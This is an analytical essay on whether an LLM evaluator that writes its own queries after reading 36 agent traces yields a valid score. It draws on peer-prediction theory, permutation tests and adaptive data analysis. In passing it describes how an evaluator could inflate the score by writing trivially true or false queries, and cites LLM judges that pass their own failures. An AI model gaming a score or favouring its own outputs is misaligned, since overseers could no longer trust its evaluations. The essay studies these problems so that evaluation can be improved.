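Robertson first replies that reading the data is the evaluator's job. In *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, he describes the traces as the evaluator's "private signal" and the 15 queries as its "decision rule", two terms from the theory of mutual evaluation. If he is right, the evaluation isn't circular just because the evaluator reads the traces.

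The theory does give the evaluator a role like a referee's, but the evaluator in the theory has the rules before it starts evaluating, as a referee normally does before a match.

### The mutual evaluation game

Robertson and Koyejo present the theory as a four-step game. Suppose three agents each summarise the same long series of news articles.

1. Chance supplies the articles, and each agent forms its own reading of each one. This reading is the agent's private signal.
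2. Each agent turns its signals into reports. An honest agent reports them as they are, while others may leave things out or make things up.
3. The evaluator, which Robertson and Koyejo call the overseer, applies a decision rule to the paired reports of every two agents, and so estimates how much information they share.
4. The mechanism pays everyone. Each agent gets the sum of its estimates with the other agents, and the overseer gets the sum of all the agents' payments.

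If $\hat I_{ij}$ is the estimate for agents $i$ and $j$, the payments are

$$u_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \hat I_{ij}, \qquad u_{\text{overseer}} = \sum_i u_i.$$

With estimates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three pairs, the agents get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the overseer gets 1.2.

The overseer is paid more when its estimates are higher, but it can't gain on average by exaggerating, because the J of any fixed rule is at most the true TVD-MI. It can only earn more on average by finding a rule whose J is closer to that value. The agents can't gain by degrading their finished reports, because of the data processing inequality. Everyone does best when the agents report honestly and the overseer estimates well.

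This works only if the overseer chooses its rule without looking at the sample, so Robertson and Koyejo define it as a rule "chosen before seeing the realized sample." Suppose two agents answer a question about ten contracts by tossing coins, and each happens to say yes five times. If their answers match on six contracts, the rule "matching answers are a real pair" has a J of 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1. If they match on only four, the same rule has a J of −0.1. Over many samples these chance results average out to zero, as they should, because the agents share no information. But an overseer that picks its rule after seeing the answers can switch to "differing answers are a real pair" in the second case and get 0.1 both times, so it is rewarded for noise.

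Rules for long texts can overfit much more. A rule that memorised which reports came in real pairs would get a perfect score of 1 on that sample, even if the reports were unrelated. So the reward that keeps an overseer honest when it commits to a rule before seeing the sample would encourage it to fit noise if it chose the rule afterwards.

### What the evaluator saw, and when

In the game, the overseer's private signal is a table of how often each pair of reports occurred, with the row and column labels removed. For the two contract-reading agents in the earlier example, the overseer would know that two of the four combinations each made up 40 percent of the pairs and the other two 10 percent each. It would not know which row or column meant yes, so it couldn't tell agents that usually agree from agents that usually contradict each other.

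The February evaluator read 36 complete traces, which goes well beyond its prescribed role. But the strict form of that role would have been useless here. No trace occurs twice, so without the labels, a table of whole traces would look the same whatever the traces contained. Robertson and Koyejo also abandon the strict form in their experiments, where their critic, the language model GPT-4o-mini, read the reports themselves.

 

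The important difference is that the February evaluator read the reports it was about to score and then wrote its questions from them, while Robertson and Koyejo's critic answered the same question about every pair, whatever the reports contained. Robertson lists this among his trial's limitations and calls the evaluator "constrained but adaptive".

Robertson could answer that the rule was in place beforehand if the rule is the whole procedure of reading the traces, writing 15 queries, applying them and computing W. His specification for the evaluator laid down that procedure without mentioning any particular finding. This is a fair way to describe the trial, but it means that the whole procedure has to be tested. Robertson and Koyejo define a rule's true positive rate as its chance of returning "real" on a fresh sample of real pairs, and its true negative rate as its chance of rejecting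 a fresh sample of shuffled ones. Measuring those rates for the whole procedure would mean repeating all of it, including writing the queries, on many groups of traces, some from a single task and some mixed from several. Robertson had only one group, and his permutation test doesn't make up for that, because it shuffled the answers to queries that the evaluator had already written for the unshuffled traces.

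### An evaluator without a payoff

The game also needs players that care about their payments. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) make the usual assumption that an agent's utility rises in proportion to its payment and doesn't otherwise depend on its reports. This excludes, for example, a reviewer who praises a restaurant because she wants to send it customers. They note that the payment could be points or course grades instead of money.

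A reward during training might serve as a payoff for a language model, but Robertson reports no training on W. His evaluator followed a prompt. It may well have estimated honestly, but the theorem that honest estimation is the overseer's best response is no evidence that it did, because this overseer had no payoff to maximise. The 36 evaluated agents had none either.

Nobody paid the evaluator, which was probably for the best. An evaluator aiming only to maximize W would have written eight queries true of every trace and seven true of none. That list would have scored perfectly under the payment formula but provided no information about the agents.

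The data processing inequality holds even without payments, because it concerns probabilities, not motives. But it has no bearing on how an evaluator picks its queries.

### Scoring rules learned from the reports

Mechanisms that use the agents' reports to decide how to score them offer a better defence of looking at the data. They grew out of a 2013 proposal by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh for yes-or-no questions. In that proposal, two agents each gain 1 point if they agree on a shared task, and lose 1 if one agent's answer on a second task matches the other's answer on a third. Agents that always say yes gain 1 and lose 1, so they get nothing for answering without doing the work.

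The scheme can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose two people grade essays from one to five, and a grade of one from the first makes a two from the second more likely than usual. Both can then earn more by reporting a one whenever they think the essay deserves a one or a two. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments covering 104 questions from online courses. The condition that makes honest grading earn the most held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more than three.

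Their solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, gives a score of 1 to any combination of answers that is more common in real pairs than in shuffled ones, even if the answers differ, and 0 to any other combination. This scoring rule is the best possible critic from the contract example. Each agent's payment is the score on a shared task minus the score on two separate tasks. Honest agents expect to earn the sum of the positive gaps, which is TVD-MI (0.30 for the contracts). No other way of reporting has a higher expected payment, because at best it collects all the positive gaps. An agent that answers without looking at the task expects to earn zero, because the gaps in each row and column sum to zero.

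An agent can still be careless in some ways without being penalized. For example, it can write "ape" for both "ape" and "monkey" if the two words occur with the same answers from the other agent.

The designer has to know which gaps are positive. When nobody knows, Shnayder and colleagues estimate the signs from the reports themselves, which seems open to the circularity objection. To avoid it, they randomly split the tasks into two halves and score each half with a table built from the reports on the other, so that no report helps choose the table that scores it. The method needs many tasks, and the number in their proof grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

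Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend the idea to almost any kind of report, including continuous quantities such as commuting times. Their mechanism learns a scoring function $K$, which judges whether two reports belong together. With total variation distance, $K$ is $+\tfrac12$ for a pair that looks real and $-\tfrac12$ for one that looks shuffled. An agent called Alice is then paid, on tasks $b$, $p$ and $q$,

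$$K(x_b, y_b) - K(x_p, y_q),$$

where $x$ stands for her reports and $y$ for those of her peer Bob. The first term uses their reports on the same task and the second uses reports on different tasks. The average payment is the J of the critic that $K$ represents.

Schoenebeck and Yu prove that the expected payment reaches its maximum when agents report honestly and the ideal function scores their reports, and that this maximum equals the information the agents' signals share. On average, a badly learned function therefore underestimates this information and never overestimates it. Honest agents also want the mechanism to learn well because a better function raises their pay, so they have no reason to mislead it.

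This is the closest that peer prediction comes to supporting Robertson's reply. An evaluator could read reports to find out which features reveal a common source, and if it did so incompetently, the only cost would be a score that is too low. However, the result holds for a function that doesn't depend on the reports it scores, and Schoenebeck and Yu take care to meet that condition. Their mechanism divides the tasks into learning tasks and scoring tasks before it does anything else. One of their learning algorithms even divides the learning tasks into three, so that its picture of real pairs and its picture of shuffled pairs come from different reports. (The split doesn't remove sampling error, and Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, explain why carrying the theory's guarantees over to real samples takes an unbiased estimator.)

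### Applying the split to the trial

In the simplest version for Robertson's trial, the evaluator would read 18 of the 36 traces, write its queries, and apply them to the other 18. The two halves could then swap places. The result would be noisier because each half contains only 153 pairs of agents, compared with 630 in the whole group. In about 2 percent of random splits, all five agents that counted from the first review would end up in the unread half, so the evaluator would write its queries without having seen the fork.

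This would deal with the selection problem among these agents, but W would still lack the protection that Schoenebeck and Yu's scores have. Their mechanism compares two agents over many independent tasks, and a poor scoring function can only lower the expected score. W uses 15 queries in place of those tasks, and the evaluator writes them itself, so a poor list of queries can push W to its maximum.

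Getting that protection would take more tasks. Suppose two agents audit each of 40 journals, which would cost around $32 at the trial's price of about 40 cents a run. The evaluator reads the traces for 20 journals, then writes a list of queries and a rule for deciding, from two sets of answers, whether both agents worked on the same journal. It applies the queries and the rule to the other 20 journals. Apart from sampling error, the rule's J on those journals would be a lower bound on the information the traces share, and careless queries would only reduce J.

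Even this design does not help with the definition problem. A rule that looked for the journal's name in both traces could get a J of 1 without measuring the quality of the analysis. Schoenebeck and Yu mention a similar worry from earlier work, that people grading assignments might coordinate on grammar, which is quick to check, and ignore whether the answers are correct.

### Committed and reoptimised critics

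Robertson returned to the timing of the evaluator's choice seven months after the trial, in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026), which compares two kinds of critic. A committed critic chooses the best rule assuming the agents are honest, and then keeps it. A reoptimised critic chooses the best rule for whatever the agents actually do. His examples are an idealised version of Correlated Agreement for the first and Schoenebeck and Yu's approach for the second.

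In his worked example, a fair coin decides whether a bit is 0 or 1, and two agents see it. The shared payoff is $1 + J/2$. When both agents report the bit honestly, the best rule is to call matching reports a real pair. Real pairs always match and shuffled pairs match half the time, so J is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the payoff is 5/4. If the first agent reverses its reports, real pairs never match, so the same rule's J falls to 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the payoff to 3/4. A reoptimised critic switches to calling differing reports a real pair, which brings the payoff back to 5/4.

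| | Committed critic | Reoptimised critic |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents report the bit | 5/4 | 5/4 |
| One agent reverses its reports | 3/4 | 5/4 |

The reversal destroys no information, since anyone who knows about it can undo it. The committed critic loses 1/2 only because its rule no longer suits the reports. Robertson calls this loss regret, and shows that it separates cleanly from any real loss of information. If $\rho$ is the distribution of reports under honesty, $\nu$ the distribution after the change, and $c$ a critic that was the best choice under honesty, then

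$$u(c,\rho) - u(c,\nu) = \bigl[V(\rho) - V(\nu)\bigr] + r(c,\nu).$$

Here $u$ is the payoff, $V$ is the payoff of the best available critic, and $r$ is the regret. In the example, the term in brackets is zero and the regret is 1/2.

He also proves that if no reporting strategy raises $V$ above its honest value, then honest agents together with a critic that is optimal for them get the highest payoff available to anyone in the game. A critic that reoptimises can't beat that payoff, so being free to look at what the agents did doesn't let it inflate the score. This supports the role reply better than anything in the February post does.

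But the comparison assumes that the critic is given the exact probability of every combination of reports, as if it had seen infinitely many, so there are no chance patterns for it to fit. With ten contracts and two coin-tossing agents, a critic with the same freedom to reoptimise got a positive score from noise. Thirty-six traces from one task are much closer to ten contracts than to an infinite sample.

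Reoptimising also has a drawback that perfect knowledge doesn't remove, because the agent that reversed every report still gets full marks. That is fine for someone who only wants to know whether the information is there, but not for someone who needs the answers to mean what they appear to mean. By Robertson's account, the trial's specification set a standard of this kind by asking for the time from the third review. Anyone could have written the query "Did the agent count from the third review?" from the specification alone, before any agent ran. If all 36 agents had counted from the first review, that query would have returned 36 noes. An evaluator that took its questions from the traces might instead have asked whether each agent counted from the first review, and recorded 36 yeses.

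The main mechanism in the September paper resembles the trial more closely, because it scores a single worker by running it repeatedly. The critic decides which outputs count as the same. In one version, the worker does a task twice, and the mechanism pays −1 if the two outputs don't match. If they match, the worker does other tasks until it produces an output that matches the first, and the mechanism pays the number of other tasks minus one. A match on the twentieth would pay 19. The worker therefore earns a lot when its output recurs on the same task but rarely appears on others. Robertson assumes here that the critic stays fixed throughout the experiment, and warns that the calculation may fail if the critic adapts to earlier outputs, but the February evaluator wrote its queries after seeing every output.

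### How much the role permits

The evaluator's role permits reading the traces, and the theory does not support an objection to the reading itself. This permission is enough for a description of these 36 traces.

But the evaluator also decided what to measure, which its role doesn't cover. In the game, someone else has already made that decision, and neither the payments nor the theorems show that an evaluator making it for itself has chosen well.

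The evaluator's prescribed role also does not support claims about agents outside the sample. Someone without that role who wrote queries from one batch of traces and tested them on another would have better evidence for such claims than an appointed evaluator that used one batch for both.

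## Does asking every agent the same questions remove the circle?

Robertson's third reply is that an evaluator that reads the traces before choosing its questions may still treat the agents fairly if they all face the same questions. In *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, the evaluator must return 15 queries and apply all of them to all 36 traces. The score "depends only on the contingency table", the record of which agents got a yes on which queries. Robertson says this separates the method from "vibes-based reading", in which someone reads the outputs and reports an impression.

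The constraint rules out several kinds of unfairness. The evaluator can't excuse one agent for omitting the sample size because the rest of its report is good, and it can't become stricter partway through the reports. It also can't give a favourite extra points, because the formula doesn't use the agents' names, and swapping two agents' labels leaves W unchanged.

Fixed yes-or-no questions can also make different judges more consistent. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) had three language models judge the answers that 16 models, including the three judges, gave in 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges scored each answer out of ten, the two that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models. When they instead answered a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each answer, every pair of judges gave the same rank to at least 14. All three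 judges used the same list, though, so their agreement doesn't show that a different list would have given the same ranking.

An employer who has already met the candidates can pick five questions that suit one of them and still ask everyone the same five. Robertson's constraint likewise leaves the evaluator free to choose which features to ask about and how many queries to use for each. It also leaves open who reads the traces to answer the queries, and how well they do it.

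### Identical agents, different scores

Suppose all 36 agents produce identical traces, and $k$ of the 15 queries get a yes. Any two agents then share a yes on $k/15$ of the queries. If their answers were unrelated, they would share one on only $(k/15)^2$. The gap is $(k/15)(1-k/15)$, and TVD-MI is twice the gap, as it was for the two agents compared earlier, so every pair scores

$$2\cdot\frac{k}{15}\left(1-\frac{k}{15}\right).$$

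| Queries that get a yes | Score of every pair, and so W |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.50 |

The agents agree perfectly in every row, and only the questions change. The evaluator can raise W without asking about anything new. If 12 queries get a yes, it can reword five of them as negatives, so that "Does the trace report a sample size?" becomes "Does the trace omit the sample size?" Seven queries now get a yes and W rises from 0.32 to 0.50, although anyone could work out the old answers from the new ones. Robertson's figure of 0.140 is between the scores perfect copies would get with 14 yeses and with 13 (0.23).

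Something similar happened in practice when Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed about a third of their 12,920 questions, including those that all 16 models passed or all failed. The average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking grew from 2.22 to 3.26 points out of 100, although the models hadn't changed. Removing questions that every model passes or fails helps with ranking, because they don't separate the models, but it also removes evidence of where the models agree.

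### What the permutation test can detect

Robertson's permutation test keeps the number of yeses for each query and randomly reassigns them among the agents. When all the agents are identical, each query has either 36 yeses or none, so every shuffled matrix is the same as the original. W then equals its shuffled average and the p-value is 1, so the test can't detect perfect agreement.

It can detect correlations between the answers to different queries, such as when an agent with a no on one query tends to have a no on another. The result depends heavily on how many queries cover the same point. In a simplified version of the fork, 31 agents count from the third review, five count from the first, and the traces are otherwise the same. An evaluator could write any of the three lists of 15 queries below. Half of the remaining queries in each list concern features that all the traces have, and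 half concern features that all the traces lack.

| Queries about the fork | W | Average W after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4825 | 0.4825 |
| Five, with a yes for the 31 agents on all of them | 0.3898 | 0.3892 |
| Five, with a yes for the 31 agents on three and for the other five agents on two | 0.4169 | 0.4170 |

With one query about the fork, shuffling only changes which five agents get the no, so W stays the same. The second list might have five queries about it: whether the agent started from the third review, whether its median was about 45 days, whether it found 82.5 percent of papers over 35 days, and two about other percentages. All five record the same choice, so each agent has five yeses or five noes. Shuffling can only mix yeses and noes within an agent, which lowers W. The original W is therefore the highest any shuffle can produce, and the p-value will be about as small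 as the number of shuffles allows, even though the excess is only 0.0006.

The third list rewords two of those queries, for example to ask whether the agent started from the first review. Every agent now has a mixture of yeses and noes, and shuffling can only make some agents' answers more uniform. No shuffle can produce a W lower than the original, although the fork and the agents have not changed.

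Robertson's matrix is messier than these, and his W is much closer to the level of coin tosses, so the examples don't show how his excess arose. But they do help to interpret his p-value of 0.0035. If each query's yeses had fallen on the agents at random, independently of the other queries, a W as far from the average as 0.140 would occur three or four times in a thousand. So the answers to at least some of his queries are probably correlated. Robertson is right that this structure is unlikely to be chance, but several queries may have recorded the same choice, and a small p-value is no evidence that the agents were reliable. The test would have found no such structure if all 36 agents had followed the specification and reported the same things.

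### Who answers the queries?

The 15 queries are a fixed function only if each answer depends on nothing except the trace and the query. A text search meets this condition, but a language model reading the trace may not. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about medical conversations when the questions were asked one at a time and all together. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same answer both ways to 89 percent of the questions, but all its answers matched for only 36 percent of the conversations. Repeating a run gave the same answers at least 98 percent of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the differences, and the models' answers depended on which other questions were on the list.

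Asking every agent the same question also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in scripted customer-service runs and asked small language models to find them. One model flagged 99 percent of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones. Another saw only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faults, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs equally often. When Mohammadi showed this model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all of those faults and flagged no clean run. In Robertson's trial, a reader that saw only the final report would similarly have had to rely on the agent's own statement of its starting date.

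A reader can favour some agents even though the formula can't. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on yes-or-no criteria that code can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas. The judges were right 81 to 91 percent of the time. On programming tests, most of them wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had the largest gap, wrongly passing its own failures 20 times as often. Robertson's agents all ran on two versions of Claude, so this kind of bias could have affected the comparison between the versions.

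Even unbiased errors would matter. A reader that is right 91 percent of the time gets about 49 of the 540 entries wrong, and flipping only 27 at random lowered W by about as much as it had exceeded the shuffled average. Robertson's queries may be easier to answer than the criteria in that study, but he gives no error rate.

### Partial remedies

Robertson fixed the three groups of queries in advance. This stops the evaluator from using all 15 queries on layout, but it doesn't prevent repetition. The starting date belongs to methodology, the median to core statistics, and the share of papers over the time limit to presentation, so queries about a single fork can appear in all three groups.

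He could have fixed the queries themselves, but this has a drawback beyond the risk of missing something. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o chose the better of two answers to difficult questions. It was right 55.6 percent of the time without criteria, 42.9 percent with criteria it wrote from the question alone, and 66.8 percent with criteria it wrote after reading sample answers. Criteria written from the question alone lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy by a similar amount, but criteria written after reading sample answers only returned it to roughly its accuracy without criteria.

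Removing redundant queries deals with repetition more directly. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives examples in which a worse response wins because overlapping criteria count one of its properties several times. Shen and colleagues reduce the weight of criteria whose answers tend to be correlated, and they can estimate those correlations without an answer key. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.0 to 73.3 percent. Their method also splits up any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses satisfy. Copying that step here would be a mistake, because it would remove the queries on which agents agree.

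If a language model decides which queries overlap, its biases may affect the decision. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) removes only exact duplicates for this reason, and also because criteria that several writers propose independently may reflect something important. The second reason is weak when one evaluator wrote the whole list. Merging the five fork queries in the second list above into one would return the tiny p-value to 1.

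Reporting base rates, the number of yeses for each agent and each query, would make W much easier to interpret. Robertson and Koyejo relate TVD-MI to Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

$p_o$ is the share of queries on which two agents match, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how many yeses each has. The paper proves an inequality between TVD-MI and $|p_o-p_e|$, but the two are equal when there are only two possible answers. Dividing TVD-MI by $1-p_e$ therefore gives the absolute value of kappa. Identical agents get a kappa of 1 whether 7, 12 or 14 queries get a yes. In the earlier example, the two agents that matched on 10 of 15 queries get a kappa of only 0.32, even though their TVD-MI of 0.16 was higher than the 0.124 of a pair that matched on all 15. If every query gets a yes, kappa is undefined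 (zero divided by zero), so a report should also give the plain percentage of matches.

Code can answer some queries without a reader. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules about traces in a formal language. For example, a rule can require that a search come before the final answer, or that every name and number in the answer appear in some tool's output. The same trace always gets the same result. Elkoussy and Perez also give less weight to checks on computed values, because one early arithmetic mistake can make many later checks fail, much as one choice of starting date can change several of Robertson's queries.

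Code can check only for what someone wrote it to check. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every planted fault of four types and none of the other two types. A rule he added later caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed.

For queries that need judgement, a second reader could answer them independently, and the report could give the agreement for each query. Running the same model twice isn't enough, since a model can repeat its own mistakes. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes a sensible procedure in which people and a language model first label a planned sample of traces, and the researchers freeze the instructions and label the rest only after checking that the labels agree. Base rates also affect agreement. If 34 of the 36 traces report a sample size, two readers who each assign 34 yeses at random will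 still agree about 90 percent of the time.

Some disagreements between readers will come from ambiguity in the query. For example, it's debatable whether an agent has "handled" a flaw in the data if it mentions the flaw but does nothing about it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that forcing a yes or no in such cases can make agreement rates misleading. The language model they chose in the usual way to rate toxic comments performed 34 percent worse than the one they chose after allowing for ambiguity. They suggest letting readers mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe". In Robertson's trial, this would show which of the 15 queries are too vague to keep. He wouldn't need to run any agent again, because his post lists all the traces as public.

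## Is the evaluator an estimator and not a judge?

Robertson's last reply is that the evaluator only estimates a quantity that the scoring rule defines. Unlike a judge, whose opinion is the score, an estimator aims at a value that exists whether or not anyone estimates it, and its skill affects only how close it gets. In *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, he also says that "the estimate is always a lower bound" on the information the outputs share. If so, a poor evaluator could underestimate that information but not overestimate it.

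The same post gives a reason to doubt this. Robertson writes that a weak evaluator might find no structure and return a score near zero, or might overfit trivial correlations and return a saturated score, near the top of the scale. The second result would be an overestimate, so the score isn't always a lower bound. Whether the bound holds depends on when the critic was chosen and what the score is supposed to estimate.

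### Why a fixed critic cannot overstate

Take any critic, and let $A$ be the set of report pairs that it labels real. Write $P^+$ for the distribution of real pairs and $P^-$ for that of shuffled pairs. The true positive rate is $P^+(A)$, and the share of shuffled pairs wrongly labelled real is $P^-(A)$, so

$$J = P^+(A) - P^-(A) = \sum_{(x,y)\in A}\bigl[P^+(x,y) - P^-(x,y)\bigr].$$

J is a sum of gaps like those in the contract table, and its largest possible value is TVD-MI, the sum of all the positive gaps. Every positive gap the critic leaves out, and every negative gap it includes, lowers J. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* adds that, in the family of measures that includes Shannon's mutual information, total variation is essentially the only one whose exact value a bounded yes-or-no critic can reach in this way.

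A critic's true J is at most TVD-MI, but in practice someone has to measure the critic's rates on a sample. If the critic was fixed before the sample was drawn, the measured rates are ordinary proportions and are right on average. The expected value of the measured J is therefore the true J, so it is also at most TVD-MI.

The J measured on a single sample can still be too high by chance, so a careful analyst subtracts a margin. With $n$ independent real pairs and $n$ independent shuffled pairs, the chance that the measured J exceeds the true one by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-nt^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. For 100 pairs of each kind, a margin of 0.173 limits that chance to 5 percent. If a fixed critic has a measured J of 0.30, the analyst can then say with 95 percent confidence that TVD-MI is at least 0.127.

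Under these conditions, Robertson's reply is correct. A critic that sorted pairs by length would probably get a low J, and the only harm would be a weak claim.

### The best of fifty useless critics

Now suppose that two agents' reports share nothing, so that TVD-MI is zero. An analyst draws 100 real and 100 shuffled pairs and tries a critic that labels half of each pile real, for reasons that have nothing to do with the difference between them. The standard error of its J is

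$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}+\frac{0.25}{100}} = 0.071.$$

On average the critic scores zero, as it should. But if the analyst tries 50 such critics with unrelated errors and keeps the one with the highest J, its expected score is about 2.25 standard errors above zero, or 0.16.

| Critics tried | Expected J of the best one, on the pairs used to choose it | Expected J of the same critic on fresh pairs |
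|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0 |

Each critic's J is still right on average, but the highest of the 50 is too high on average because favourable errors helped it win. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the regression version of this double dipping, known as Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst uses the same data to select variables and fit a model to them.

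The correction is easy if the analyst lists the 50 critics in advance. Allowing each critic a fiftieth of the 5 percent risk raises the margin from 0.173 to 0.263, and a winning score of 0.16 no longer supports any claim. Dwork and colleagues explain that correction is difficult when the choice of hypotheses depends on earlier analyses of the same data. An evaluator that reads 36 traces and writes 15 queries leaves no list of the queries it would have written if the traces had been different, so nobody can count them.

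The requirement to return a short list does limit overfitting. Dwork and colleagues point out that if an analyst's choice takes only $k$ bits to write down, there are at most $2^k$ possible choices, and a margin of error can cover them all. But keeping that margin small may take a lot of data. If each of 15 queries took 50 bits to specify, the list would take 750 bits, and keeping the margin at 0.1 would require about 52,000 independent pairs of each kind. This is a worst-case figure, and an evaluator that isn't searching for a high score will overfit much less.

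### A choice built into W

W involves a selection of this kind even if the evaluator writes its queries blind. With yes-or-no answers, only two critics matter. One labels matching answers a real pair, the other labels differing answers a real pair, and their J values are equal in size and opposite in sign. The TVD-MI formula drops the sign of every gap. Applied to a sample, it therefore gives each of the 630 pairs of agents, separately, the score of whichever critic did better on those 15 answers.

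This choice produces the floor of 0.100 calculated earlier for coin tosses. Because the statistic averages 0.100 when the true value is zero, it is not a lower bound.

Robertson could fix this simply by using the rule "matching answers are a real pair" for every pair of agents and keeping the negative scores. Coin-toss answers would then score zero on average, and flipping half the entries of the response matrix would bring W down to about zero instead of 0.101. He would still need the comparison with shuffled matrices, because some queries get many more yes answers than others. The measure would no longer give credit to pairs of agents that systematically contradict each other, but that matters little in a measure of reliability.

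### Correcting for the choice of queries

Splitting the sample is the most direct fix. In the version described above, the evaluator writes its queries from 18 traces and applies them to the other 18. In the example with 50 useless critics, scoring the winner on 100 new pairs of each kind brings its expected J back to zero. The split also makes the permutation test more meaningful, because the queries no longer depend on the answers the test shuffles.

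The split has to separate the agents, not just the pairs. If the evaluator reads the pair of agents 1 and 2, and the scoring half contains the pair of agents 1 and 3, the evaluator has already seen agent 1 when it scores the second pair.

Another fix is to use all the data for both purposes but repeat the query-writing inside every permutation. The 50 critics show why the repetition is necessary. Suppose the analyst keeps the winner, whose J is 0.16, and recomputes its J after each of many random permutations of the "real" and "shuffled" labels. The results average zero with a standard error of 0.071, so 0.16 gets a p-value of about 0.012 and looks significant. If the analyst instead picks the best of the 50 again after each permutation, the winners' J values also average 0.16, so the original result looks ordinary.

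Robertson's permutation test is of the first kind, since it keeps the queries and shuffles only the answers. The second kind can't start from his response matrix, which doesn't exist until someone has written the queries. It would suit the design with two agents and 40 journals:

1. The evaluator reads the paired traces, writes its queries and a rule for recognising a real pair, and gets a J.
2. The analyst shuffles which of the second agent's traces goes with which of the first agent's.
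3. A fresh run of the evaluator, with the same instructions and no memory of other runs, goes through the whole of step 1 on the shuffled set.
4. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 another 98 times.

If the original J is higher than all 99 others, its p-value is 0.01. The test requires 100 runs of the evaluator instead of one.

Neither procedure is enough if the evaluator keeps revising its queries. Suppose it writes a list, sees the score on the held-out traces, improves the list and tries again. After 50 rounds it has picked the best-scoring of 50 lists, and the held-out traces no longer provide an independent test. Machine-learning competitions have the same problem when entrants submit many times and watch the leaderboard. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for that case.

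Dwork and colleagues offer a more general solution, a reusable holdout. In their main algorithm, Thresholdout, the analyst can study a training set freely but can access the holdout only through a program. The analyst proposes a measure that gives every item a value between 0 and 1, and the program compares its average on the two sets. If the averages are close, the analyst learns only that, but if they are far apart, the analyst learns that the measure has overfitted and receives the holdout average with random noise added. This reveals so little about the holdout that the analyst can't tune later measures to its chance features.

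J fits this format because, with equal numbers of real and shuffled pairs, a critic labels a share $(1+J)/2$ of them correctly, so a J of 0.30 means 65 percent correct. The evaluator could submit one critic after another, and the program would check whether each did about as well on pairs the evaluator had never seen as on those it had. The number of critics the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than the square of that size.

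A second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether the variables an analyst would select on it largely overlap with those selected on the training set. For agents, a second evaluator could write its own queries from the held-out traces, and the program would report only whether they mostly agree with the first evaluator's. This would help check whether the first evaluator's queries captured recurring features of the agents' work or features that happened to appear in one batch.

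Thresholdout's guarantees assume independent draws from one distribution and depend on the size of the holdout. With 18 traces, the noise would probably obscure the 0.010 by which W exceeded its shuffled average.

### What is W an estimate of?

These procedures all assume a definite quantity to estimate. Robertson thinks there is one, and describes different evaluators as different estimators "of the same latent shared-information quantity." In the theory, the quantity is clear because many sources are drawn at random and the outputs in a shuffled pair come from separate draws.

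The February trial had only one source. W compares two agents' answers to the same query with their answers to different queries. The evaluator wrote those queries, so it created the population that both kinds of pair come from. Evaluators with different lists of queries are more like thermometers in different rooms than thermometers in the same room, so a disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that one is wrong.

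The theory's quantity, TVD-MI, depends on which tasks the agents could have been given in this trial. If auditing TMLR is the only possible task, a shuffled pair also consists of two TMLR traces. Because the agents ran independently, real and shuffled pairs then have the same distribution, so TVD-MI is zero and the reported W of 0.140 is too high. If TMLR is one of many journals the agents might have audited, a reader could match the traces by the journal's name, and TVD-MI would be close to 1. The reported W is below that, but any W would be, because W can't exceed 0.498 with 15 queries, and its calculation uses no traces about other journals.

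Robertson's argument would work if there were many tasks and the queries were written beforehand. The answers to the queries are derived from the traces, so by the data processing inequality they can't share more information than the traces do. Apart from sampling error, a score based on the answers would be a lower bound on a well-defined quantity.

The comparison also changes between his papers. Robertson and Koyejo asked their critic whether two responses came from the same source. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* describes a judge that decides whether responses came from the same agent or different agents. The trial compares queries. All three can be legitimate measurements, but a value of 0.14 means something different in each.

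Schoenebeck and Yu assume that tasks are independent draws from one distribution. The 15 queries don't meet that condition, because one evaluator composed them as a whole list and the instructions required five of each type. Several queries may also record the same choice. This weakens any defense of W that treats the queries as a sample of the questions one could ask about the traces. Treating them as the whole population avoids this difficulty, but W then describes one table exactly and doesn't estimate anything.

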